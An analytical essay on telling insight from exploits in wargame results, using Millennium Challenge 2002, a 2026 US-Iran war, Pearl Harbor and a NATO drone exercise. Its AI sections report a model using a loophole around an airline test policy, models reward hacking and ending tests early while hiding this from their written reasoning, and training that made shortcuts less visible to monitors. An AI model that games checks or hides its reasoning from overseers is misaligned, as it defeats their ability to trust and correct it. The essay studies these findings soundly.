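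The full procedure takes time that umpires may not have. They traditionally rule on a move overnight, and Compton and colleagues warn that complex simulations can take up all of that time and need human decisions while they run. It makes sense to save the full procedure for the critical step and a few comparison cases.

More judges help only if they think independently. Rubel describes a military organization that gave a finding more weight the more often it came up in different games. In practice, it was counting comments by senior experts, many of whom repeated the same views from game to game.

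Careful rulings can't make a game's outcome informative if the organizers chose it in advance. In free adjudication, umpires sometimes decide what situation the next move requires, then choose battle results that would produce it. Rubel thinks such games can still expose defects in a plan, but he says they can't show who would win.

### Why intention does not settle validity

An evaluator can find the critical step faster from a winner's own explanation than from a log. But the player's intention doesn't determine whether the strategy is sound. Someone who sets out to abuse the radar rules may find a blind spot that real radars also have.

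A surprising solution can be hard to classify even when the player explains it openly. In a customer-service test that Anthropic reported in November 2025, its model Claude Opus 4.5 dealt with simulated airline customers. The airline's policy did not allow changes to basic economy flights, so the model was supposed to refuse such requests. But the policy did let basic economy passengers change cabin, and passengers in a higher cabin could change their flights. The model offered to upgrade the customer first and then change the flight, which the test counted as a failure.

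Anthropic's launch announcement, quoted in dave.engineer's *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025), called the solution "insightful (and legitimate)", while its *Claude Opus 4.5 System Card*, the technical report released with the model, called it a loophole that led to an outcome the policy was designed to prevent. The system card also described a second loophole, in which the model treated canceling and rebooking as different from modifying a booking.

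Which description is better depends on what the airline wants from the rule. If the aim is to make people pay more for flexibility, a customer who buys the upgrade has done so, and the airline has lost nothing. But according to the system card, the model could also move the customer back to the cheaper cabin afterward. If the airline refunded the difference, the customer would have changed a basic ticket without paying for flexibility, and the rule would be pointless. The evaluator should therefore look closely at the downgrade, and also check whether real airlines let passengers buy their way out of a basic fare. If they do, the upgrade would work outside the test as well.

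The model's reasoning, partly quoted in the system card, makes its intention fairly clear. The model listed the steps and concluded, "This would be within policy!" Anthropic thought the model acted out of empathy for customers in difficult circumstances. Neither the reasoning nor the motive shows what the airline meant, and a model with no concern for the customer could have taken the same route. AI models also disagreed about the case when the blogger thezvi put it to them in *Claude Opus 4.5*. Opus leaned toward helping the customer, while Grok 4.1, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 sided with the airline.

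Motive matters more to a company deciding whether to use the model. A model that works around one rule to help a distressed customer may do the same with a rule that protects someone else. Anthropic found that the behavior stopped when the policy said it was meant to prevent every path to a modification. This suggests that the model would follow the rule's purpose once it was stated. The same test would be of little use in a wargame, because explaining a rule's purpose to Red might stop Red from making a move that a real enemy would still make.

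### How far to trust a model's written reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An evaluator trying to explain a surprising win will want to read it, but it may leave out the real cause.

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested this by asking models the same questions with and without a hint about the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, very probably because of the hint, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so only about one time in four, according to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026). Anthropic also trained models on tasks where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in most of the tests they mentioned it less than 2 percent of the time.

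Even incomplete reasoning can help catch exploits. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used a second AI model to monitor OpenAI's reasoning models on programming tasks. One trick was to end the tests early so that the program appeared to pass. Naru News reports that the monitor caught 60 percent of these cases when it had only the model's actions, and 95 percent when it also had the reasoning. The monitor didn't have to be as capable as the model it monitored.

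Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), adds that this was a small run and not part of any production model. Words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 percent more frequent. In a similar run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

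Someone who counted only the admitted shortcuts would have thought the model was improving. Suppose it took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and admitted 888 of them. If the total rose by 26 percent, in line with the signs in its solutions, it would have taken 1,260 by the end and admitted about 801, about 10 percent fewer than at the start.

The same figures show how much an evaluator can learn from reasoning that mentions no exploit. The table starts from the 42 percent chance that a winning move reflects insight and assumes that the reasoning behind a genuine insight never mentions an exploit.

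| Exploits the reasoning leaves out | Comparable result | Chance of insight if no exploit is mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| 11.2% | Google's run, at the start | 87% |
| 36.4% | Google's run, at the end | 67% |
| 75% | Anthropic's hint test | 50% |
| 98% | Anthropic's flawed-scoring test | 43% |

Only the first row passes the navy's 80 percent threshold from the earlier example. An evaluator will rarely know which row applies to a particular model. The rates also come from tasks very different from wargames and cover only shortcuts that researchers could detect in some other way.

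Reasoning can be false as well as incomplete. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes an attempt to reproduce earlier research on models that learn to cheat in training. When the researchers added a common penalty that keeps a model close to its original behavior, the model still learned to cheat. Its reasoning described solving the problem properly, even though nobody had penalized it for mentioning shortcuts.

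An admission is much stronger evidence than silence. If a model's reasoning includes a plan to attack through a gap in the radar rules, the evaluator knows where to look, but not whether real radars have the same gap. An innocent explanation should also be tested. If the stated reason for a win is a weak northern flank, the evaluator can strengthen that flank and replay the game with the same plan. If the plan wins just as easily, the weak flank probably wasn't the cause.

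People's explanations also need to be checked, especially after a famous win, when the winner already knows the outcome. Before each important move, the evaluator can ask players to write down what they expect to happen and what would make the move fail. An umpire could then check those predictions against the log, and might find that Red's player won for a reason he never considered.

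## Evidence from live trials and real wars

A real war has none of a game's programming errors, so it can test a strategy in a way that no replay can. But a war never repeats the game's conditions exactly, and it tests only what somebody tries. To judge transfer (whether a strategy succeeds outside the game where a player found it), the evaluator has to match each part of the strategy to the events that provide evidence about it.

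### Splitting a strategy into claims

A strategy usually rests on several claims, some of which may be false. For each claim, the evaluator writes down what should happen if it is true, under what conditions, and which result would count against it. This is best done before the events, or by someone who hasn't followed them. The evaluator then checks whether the conditions held. If they didn't, the outcome is only weak evidence for or against the claim.

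Red's plan in Millennium Challenge 2002 contains at least three claims. A salvo here means a group of missiles that arrive together.

| Claim | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A salvo can overwhelm a fleet's defenses | When many missiles arrive at once, several hit | Ships at close range stop large salvos |
| Dispersed command survives attack | Units keep fighting toward a common goal after losing their leaders | Attacks stop or become random |
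| Cheap weapons can deny access to a strait | Ships that need the strait stop using it | Traffic recovers while the attacks continue |

Without such a list, it is easy to count a loose resemblance as confirmation. In the simulated war of 2002 and the real one of 2026, the United States fought Iran or an Iran-like enemy in the Gulf and had more trouble than it expected. Suppose some kind of trouble was 80 percent likely if Red's plan was an insight and 70 percent likely if it was an exploit, because the narrow strait favors the defender of the coast in either case. An evaluator's confidence that the plan was an insight should then rise only from 50 to 53 percent. Other resemblances are not evidence, such as the fact that Red hit a simulated Abraham Lincoln carrier group in 2002 and the real Abraham Lincoln went to war against Iran in 2026.

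That war began on February 28, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz to shipping a few days later. In early December, after a truce and several rounds of renewed fighting, the two sides were still attacking each other's ships.

### Missiles against warships

The record so far counts against the first claim. *The Price of Doubt* (Jackson, 2026), an essay by a US Marine Corps planner, describes American warships' near-perfect record of intercepting cruise missiles, drones and small boats in the first three months. *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East* (Bahtic, 2026) reports that the destroyer Spruance alone destroyed 12 drones and four anti-ship cruise missiles during its deployment.

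The closest thing to a direct test came in early May, when three destroyers left the Gulf through the strait under attack from missiles, drones and boats. Pulse Nigeria's *US Navy destroys Iranian missile facilities following attack on ships* (2026) reproduces a White House post that reported no damage to the destroyers. Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, which runs the coastal missiles and fast boats, said the destroyers had suffered "significant damage" and fled, according to The Deep Dive's *Iran and the US Both Claim Victory After Hormuz Engagement* (2026).

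The same disagreement came up again in June, when Iranian state media reported attacks on US ships near the strait and Pitas (2026), in *US military says none of its warships struck in Strait of Hormuz*, relayed the American denial. CENTCOM (2026), the US command for the region, announced that Iran had launched ballistic missiles toward two warships on September 5. WNYC's *US military hits 3 Iranian oil tankers* identified them as an aircraft carrier and a destroyer and reported that nobody aboard was hurt. Three days later, CENTCOM's *U.S. Destroys 5 IRGC Tankers After Iran Targets Another American Warship* (2026) reported that a warship had evaded two more attacks. The Guard then claimed hits on two destroyers, according to Naval Today's *Iran says ballistic missiles struck two US Navy destroyers* (2026), and the Americans denied it the next day, according to Naval Today's *US denies Iranian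 claims of strikes on two navy destroyers* (2026).

Both governments have reasons to mislead, but the American denials are more credible about sinkings than about minor damage. Serious damage to a destroyer is hard to hide because the ship needs a shipyard and the crew have families who would find out. Smaller losses can stay out of the news for a while. On September 14 a missile hit a vessel in the strait and injured eight Marines, and the public learned of it two weeks later. *US Marines Injured by Iranian Attack on Ship* (DeCamp, 2026) cites an NBC report in which officials would say only that the vessel was not a Navy ship. The article adds that the Pentagon had quietly put dozens of sailors on its casualty list that month.

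Even if every American statement is accurate, the interceptions don't settle the claim. Suppose the 16 drones and missiles that Spruance destroyed were everything Iran fired at it. A defense that stopped only 83 percent of attackers would produce a perfect record of 16 about one time in twenty. In the earlier invented example, with five missiles aimed at each of 19 ships, the same defense would lose 11 or 12 ships. The whole fleet's record must be much longer, and it would narrow the range of plausible interception rates if the Navy published the number of shots.

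The totals also leave out how many missiles reached one ship at the same time. A ship that could engage eight missiles at once and stop 99 percent of them would look almost perfect for months against salvos of four, but if twelve arrived together, four would come in unopposed. "Evaded" is even less informative than "intercepted", since a ballistic missile can miss a moving ship without anyone shooting at it.

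The May passage is still some evidence against the salvo claim, because the destroyers were close to the coast and Iran knew where they were. Suppose the chance of losing at least one of them was 50 percent if the claim is right and 10 percent if it's wrong. Their safe passage would then lower the probability that the claim is right from 50 percent to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9), or about 36 percent. The months in which carriers stayed out of reach of most of Iran's weapons should hardly change the estimate, because distant ships would be expected to survive whether or not the claim is right.

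### A command that lost its leaders

The second claim has held up much better. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, died in the opening days of the war. Just Security's *What A War Game Already Told Us About Iran* describes a "mosaic" defense, in which the Guard's 31 provincial commands have advance authority to launch attacks. Iran's foreign minister acknowledged that some units had become isolated and were acting on earlier orders, though a diplomat has reason to blame embarrassing attacks on units he can't reach.

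After three months of strikes, Jackson judged that the Guard's mobile missiles, drones and fast boats were "largely intact". They were still active in the autumn. ABC News' *Strait of Hormuz attacks have increased to highest level* (2026) cites British maritime authorities who counted 31 attacks in and around the strait in October, compared with 53 in the previous seven months. The Jerusalem Post's *CENTCOM destroys IRGC drone boat attempting to mine Strait of Hormuz* reports that in late November US forces destroyed an unmanned Iranian boat that they said was about to lay mines.

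Weapons can survive without a functioning command, so an evaluator should look for signs of a common purpose. Iran showed several such signs. It set up a permit system for friendly ships. When exporters began sending small tankers through with their tracking off and moving the oil to larger ships outside, Iran's attacks shifted toward that route. On November 8 it struck an Omani island in the strait that has radar and satellite equipment. But on April 18 somebody attacked the tanker Sanmar Herald although it held a valid Iranian permit. That could be a simple mistake, or it could be because many local commanders are allowed to fire without asking.

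The exercise provided little support for this claim. On July 27, 2002, Blue had not yet attacked Red's headquarters, so Red's strike didn't depend on surviving an attack. By the time Blue was hitting Red hard, the control group was directing Red's units. The war is therefore the first serious test of the idea.

The two methods also differ in that Van Riper's couriers and signal lamps kept new orders secret, while Iran's commanders can fight without new orders. Just Security traces the Iranian system to what Iranian officers learned in the war with Iraq in the 1980s, even though the same article calls it Van Riper's architecture "adopted wholesale". Dispersed command may be only part of the explanation, because Iran has a long coast and plenty of cheap, easily hidden weapons, many of which would have survived under a more centralized command too.

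### Closed to whom?

Whether Iran has denied access to the strait depends on whose access one means and how one measures it. Warships have gone through, but most merchant ships stopped. Jackson puts commercial traffic in late May at less than a tenth of its pre-war level. *Vessels trickle through Strait of Hormuz as Middle East conflict persists* (Tan, 2026) reports only a dozen crossings by visible commodity ships over a September weekend, down from 35 a week before. *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites Joint Maritime Information Center figures showing that, by early December, visible crossings stood at 6 percent of the pre-war average of 138 a day, or about eight ships.

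A ship is "visible" when its transponder, the radio that broadcasts its position, is on, and many tankers switch theirs off. gCaptain's *Iran Intensifies Hormuz Tanker Attacks Just as Oil Prices Slide* (2026) reports that the data firm Kpler estimated about 13.4 million barrels of oil a day were getting out at the start of November and about 10 million by November 10. The strait carried around 20 million before the war. In the same autumn, Iran had stopped 94 percent of traffic measured by visible ships, but between a third and a half measured by estimated oil volume. An evaluator who had not chosen a measure in advance could support either conclusion.

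The November attacks give a rough idea of the risk. The Washington Institute, a think tank, counted 33 strikes on commercial ships that month, 18 of them on crude oil tankers. If each tanker carries a million barrels, moving 10 million barrels a day takes about 300 loaded crossings a month. Eighteen strikes would then be one for every 17 loaded crossings, or one for every 33 crossings if the empty return trips count too. Some of the ships Iran hit weren't crossing, so the true risk per trip is probably lower, but it would still be extraordinarily high for a merchant ship.

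Jackson argues that this is how the strait closes. Insurers price the chance that one missile gets through and the chance that the danger will still be there next month, not the number of missiles the Navy stops. His best evidence is the Red Sea, where container traffic through the Suez Canal fell by about 75 percent even though American and allied warships intercepted most of what Yemen's Houthi movement fired from early 2024. Traffic stayed low even when the attacks paused. In the 1980s, by contrast, Kuwaiti oil kept moving after the United States put its flag on eleven tankers and so took on much of the risk itself.

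If Jackson is right, the third claim is true for a reason that had little to do with Red's win. Red sank warships with missiles in a few minutes, whereas Iran has frightened shipowners for nine months without sinking any American warship. The small boats that feature in most retellings of 2002 have again done poorly. Wills, a retired naval officer, writes in *There has been no US naval ‘failure’ in the Strait of Hormuz* that armed helicopters have repeatedly driven them off. When a real outcome matches the game's but has a different cause, it is evidence for that cause and not for the one in the game.

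The drop in ship crossings overstates what Iran's weapons achieved, because the United States stopped some of the ships that would otherwise have crossed. It has blockaded Iran's own trade since April 13, except for a pause between June 18 and July 13.

### Two readings of the war

Just Security argues that the war bore out the exercise. Two months in, Iran's government had survived, its scattered units were still fighting after heavy strikes, and the strait was closed. The article also sees a parallel in the diplomacy, since Blue refused Red's attempts to talk in 2002, and the 2026 attack came a day after Oman announced a breakthrough in negotiations.

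Several of the article's parallels fail when compared with Van Riper's own report. The article gives the speedboats a large part in overwhelming the fleet, but he wrote that small boats had minimal effect. It also says that his report predicted what a cornered adversary would do next, but the main event of the exercise was a first strike by Red, and Iran didn't strike first in 2026. Red's government survived in 2002 at the end of weeks that the control group had scripted. Governments also outlast air campaigns often enough that many people would have predicted that outcome without a wargame.

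Wills (2026) argues for nearly the opposite conclusion in *Damn the Cruise Missiles and Full Speed Ahead in Hormuz*. He takes the destroyers' passages as proof that the Guard failed to keep the US Navy out, a mission it had prepared for over more than forty years. He works for a center attached to the Navy League, which campaigns for a strong navy, but it is hard to dispute that the Navy had lost no ship in combat by the time of his July article.

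Wills was answering Mark Cancian, an analyst at another think tank, who had written that the Navy failed to plan for keeping the strait open. He argued that the Navy can't have lost a battle it was never ordered to fight, because the decision not to force the strait was political. That is a fair defense, but it also means that the Navy didn't win that battle and that Iran's missiles were never tested against the fleet in the conditions of 2002. Brookings' *A sinking feeling* (2026) noted in June that US forces had been unable to reopen the strait fully or clear its mines.

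The war supports some of the claims behind Red's plan and weakens others, but both readings treat the plan as a single claim that the war could prove or disprove. The war supports dispersed command fairly well. It also supports the claim that a strait can be closed to much commercial shipping, but contradicts the claim that it can be closed to destroyers. It has somewhat weakened the claim about salvos, although the attacker faced much worse conditions than Red did.

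### How the conditions differed

| Condition | Exercise, 2002 | War, 2026 | Side the change helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| First blow | Red, by surprise | The United States and Israel | United States |
| Position of the fleet | Carrier and landing ships inside the Gulf | Carriers far out at sea, destroyers on short runs | United States |
| Ship defenses | One known fault, possibly switched off | Working, with 24 more years of development | United States |
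| Drones | Little or no role | A main weapon | Iran |
| Main targets | Warships | Tankers and cargo ships | Iran |
| Length | Minutes | More than nine months | Iran |

The first strike matters most for the salvo claim. American and Israeli aircraft flew over a thousand sorties in the first day. Naval News' *US Strikes Destroy Iran’s Main Naval Assets* (2026) reports satellite images of the Makran, a converted tanker of about 121,000 tons used as a floating base, burning at its berth. Whatever Iran later fired at American ships came from a force that had already lost some of its launchers, radars and commanders, whereas Red in 2002 chose the moment and fired everything it wanted to.

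The distance that Navy ships kept is harder to interpret. Viscovich (2026) writes in *The Iran War Highlights New Realities and Changing Paradigms* that carriers stayed far out at sea, beyond the reach of drone swarms and anti-ship cruise missiles, and that close escort of merchant ships put destroyers at too much risk. Wills thinks that close escort is often unnecessary because modern ships can protect tankers from a distance. On Viscovich's account, the Navy behaved as though Red's strike could happen. That experienced officers took the danger seriously is some evidence that it was real, but officers can be wrong about a danger they never test.

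The 24 years of adaptation create a similar problem. Wills credits a surface warfare training program and experience against the Houthis. If the 2002 exercise also made the Navy more careful, Red's success would partly explain Iran's failure to sink a ship. This is only a possibility, since the Navy had enough other reasons to be careful, but it means that a strategy's failure in war can't by itself show that it would have failed when someone first thought of it.

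Drones and the choice of targets favored Iran, and they mostly affect the third claim. A shipping company can't shoot back, and a $20,000 drone can damage a tanker. Van Riper's team was trying to sink an invasion fleet, so the exercise provided almost no information about what tanker owners and insurers would do. An evaluator in 2002 who wanted to learn about commercial shipping would have needed a different game that included insurers.

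### Pearl Harbor in 1932 and 1941

The wargame result that seems to have come true most exactly is from a joint exercise of the US Army and Navy in 1932. At dawn on Sunday, February 7, Rear Admiral Harry Yarnell launched about 150 aircraft from the carriers Saratoga and Lexington, northeast of Oahu, and surprised the defenders of Pearl Harbor. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor by surprise on Sunday, December 7, 1941, with about 350 aircraft from six carriers.

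Some of the story is legend. Popular versions say Yarnell "sank" the battleships at their moorings, but the main fleet was based in California until 1940, and Yarnell left his own side's battleships behind to make the raid. Other versions say the umpires declared him the winner, then reversed themselves because attacking on a Sunday was unfair. Like the stories about Red's motorcycle couriers, this claim usually comes without a document from the time, so an evaluator shouldn't rely on it.

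The Navy did not forget the idea. Saratoga raided Pearl Harbor again in a 1938 exercise. In January 1941, the Secretary of the Navy warned the Secretary of War that a conflict with Japan might well begin with a surprise attack there. That March, the commanders of the Army and Navy air forces in Hawaii described a dawn attack from carriers as the most likely and dangerous form such an attack could take. Japan's planners did not need to copy Yarnell, because British carrier aircraft had torpedoed Italian battleships in harbor at Taranto in November 1940.

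The exercise contained several claims, and 1941 bears on them unequally:

- Carriers could get within flying range of Oahu before anyone found them. This held in 1941, over a much longer and rougher voyage than Yarnell's, and although the defenders now had radar. An operator saw the aircraft coming, and an officer took them for American bombers.
- The defenders' aircraft would be on the ground. This also held, and the Army had made it worse by parking its planes close together to guard them against saboteurs.
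- Aircraft could then destroy a fleet in the harbor. The exercise could not test this without live weapons or the fleet. It depended on Japan's finned torpedoes, which were not ready until 1941.
- The carriers would get away. The umpires doubted that carriers could attack Oahu against strong defending aviation without great losses. Japan lost 29 aircraft and no carriers.

The last result doesn't clearly refute the umpires, because their doubt applied to strong defending aviation, and in 1941 most of the defending aircraft never left the ground. The umpires might have been right if Hawaii had been forewarned.

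The most striking similarities between the 1932 exercise and the 1941 attack add the least evidence. A raid on a random day has a one in seven chance of falling on a Sunday, and anyone planning a surprise would choose a weekend dawn anyway. People also remember the 1932 exercise because of the 1941 attack. In another large exercise, in 1929, Saratoga's aircraft made a successful surprise attack on the Panama Canal, but few people mention it because no enemy ever bombed the canal.

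### A drone team in Estonia

In May 2025, Estonia's Hedgehog exercise brought together more than 16,000 troops from a dozen NATO countries. About ten Ukrainians with experience of drone warfare played part of the opposing force. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that in roughly half a day they scored 17 armored vehicles destroyed and about 30 other strikes. A participant told the paper that the NATO troops had walked around and parked their vehicles without camouflage.

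The evaluator can compare this game with a war fought at the same time. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, reported in February 2025 that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 percent of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed. This agrees with the general lesson that a force that drones can see is in serious danger.

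Figures in the same report suggest that the score was too high for so small a team. Depending on the place and the pilot, 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets, and most of those that hit an armored vehicle failed to destroy it. A single drone therefore had less than a 20 percent chance of destroying a vehicle in the best case, and less than a 10 percent chance in the worst. At those rates, destroying 17 vehicles would take at least 85 drones and perhaps more than 170, which ten people might not manage to fly in half a day.

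How far this reduces the result depends on how the umpires scored a strike. If they counted a vehicle as lost whenever a drone reached it, they left out both kinds of failure. Peacetime exercises also tend to limit jamming, one of the main reasons drones miss, because it disrupts civilian radio and air traffic. But troops who have been under attack for years hide better than these did, so the real crews that missed so often had harder targets.

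The finding about camouflage doesn't depend on these numbers, since the drones did find the vehicles. As with the F-16 pilot who lost to a program in 2020, the defeat could expose a bad habit even if the score was wrong. The organizers would have to apply hit rates from the front and recount to learn how many vehicles would have been destroyed.

### Strategies that leave no record

The fact that a plan was never carried out in a real war is not evidence that it would have failed. Japan, for example, built giant submarines that carried aircraft, intending to bomb the locks of the Panama Canal, but it changed the target in 1945, and the war ended before the submarines attacked anything.

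A strategy may go untried because nobody thought of it, because it looked too weak, or because the other side had prepared for it. The last case is the most misleading. If a navy learns from a game that its ships are vulnerable near a coast and keeps them away, the enemy gets no chance to sink them there. Critics can later point out that no enemy ever did what Red did in the game, even though the navy's precaution prevented it.

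Even a long record of real attempts can give the wrong success rate, because attackers choose when to try. Suppose an attack works 80 percent of the time against an unprepared fleet and 10 percent of the time against a prepared one. The fleet is unprepared in 10 of 100 crises. The attacker strikes in all 10 of these and in 5 of the other 90. On average, that gives 8.5 successes in 15 attempts, or 57 percent. If the attacker had struck in every crisis, the average rate would have been 17 percent.

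The opposite bias is also possible. If the fleet prepares whenever an attack seems likely, and the enemy attacks anyway, almost all recorded attacks will be against prepared fleets. Only about 10 percent of them will have succeeded, and a planner may conclude that preparation is unnecessary.

An evaluator can get a little evidence from what people did to guard against the strategy. Orders to keep carriers at a distance, spending on defenses against salvos, and an enemy's abandoned plans all show that somebody took the threat seriously, but not whether the threat was real.

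### Testing one component at a time

Even when a wargame strategy can't be carried out in full, a trial may be able to measure one or two of the steps it depends on. Nobody can sink a fleet to test Red's strike, but one critical step, the failure of the ships' defenses, can be measured directly. The US Navy has tested ship defenses on a retired destroyer, the former Paul F. Foster, which it can steer by remote control while target missiles fly at it, so that no crew is at risk.

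Such a trial is much more useful if, besides counting hits, evaluators use radar and cameras to record when the ship detected each missile, when it fired and how close the interceptor came. They can then see why a defense failed and replace guesses in the game with measured values. They should also increase the number of missiles that arrive together until the defense begins to fail, because the wartime record doesn't show how many that takes.

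Trials are expensive, and a few successes prove less than people expect. The table gives the lowest interception rate at which every trial would still succeed one time in twenty. The last column applies that rate to the hypothetical attack with five missiles aimed at each of 19 ships.

| Interceptions without a miss | Lowest plausible rate | Ships lost at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 47% | 18.6 |
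| 10 | 74% | 14.8 |
| 16 | 83% | 11.5 |
| 59 | 95% | 4.3 |
| 299 | 99% | 0.9 |

Ten perfect shots, though impressive, don't rule out losing most of the fleet. A navy that can't afford 59 shots can combine fewer shots with detailed records from real engagements. US ships have faced hundreds of drones and missiles since 2024. These attacks amount to an unplanned trial, and the Navy has data on them that outsiders don't.

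Other steps of Red's plan would need other trials. An exercise could test whether Blue could have seen the attack coming by sending boats and low-flying aircraft toward a ship through ordinary traffic, on a date the crew doesn't know, and recording when the crew recognizes the threat. To test dispersed command, the organizers could cut off a headquarters without warning and measure how long its units keep working toward the same goal. To test the Hedgehog result, pilots could fly drones with live warheads at old armored vehicles while someone jams the drones' signals.

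Live trials can have artifacts too. Crews who know when a missile is coming will be ready for it, target missiles may fly straighter than an enemy's, and safety rules exclude the most dangerous approaches, as they did when AI programs flew real fighters. Multiplying the results of separate trials also assumes that the steps don't affect one another. But a crew may shoot worse after being surprised, and will shoot worse if their ship is already burning. The evaluator should therefore run at least one trial that combines the critical steps, such as an unannounced salvo against a crew that is busy with ordinary traffic.
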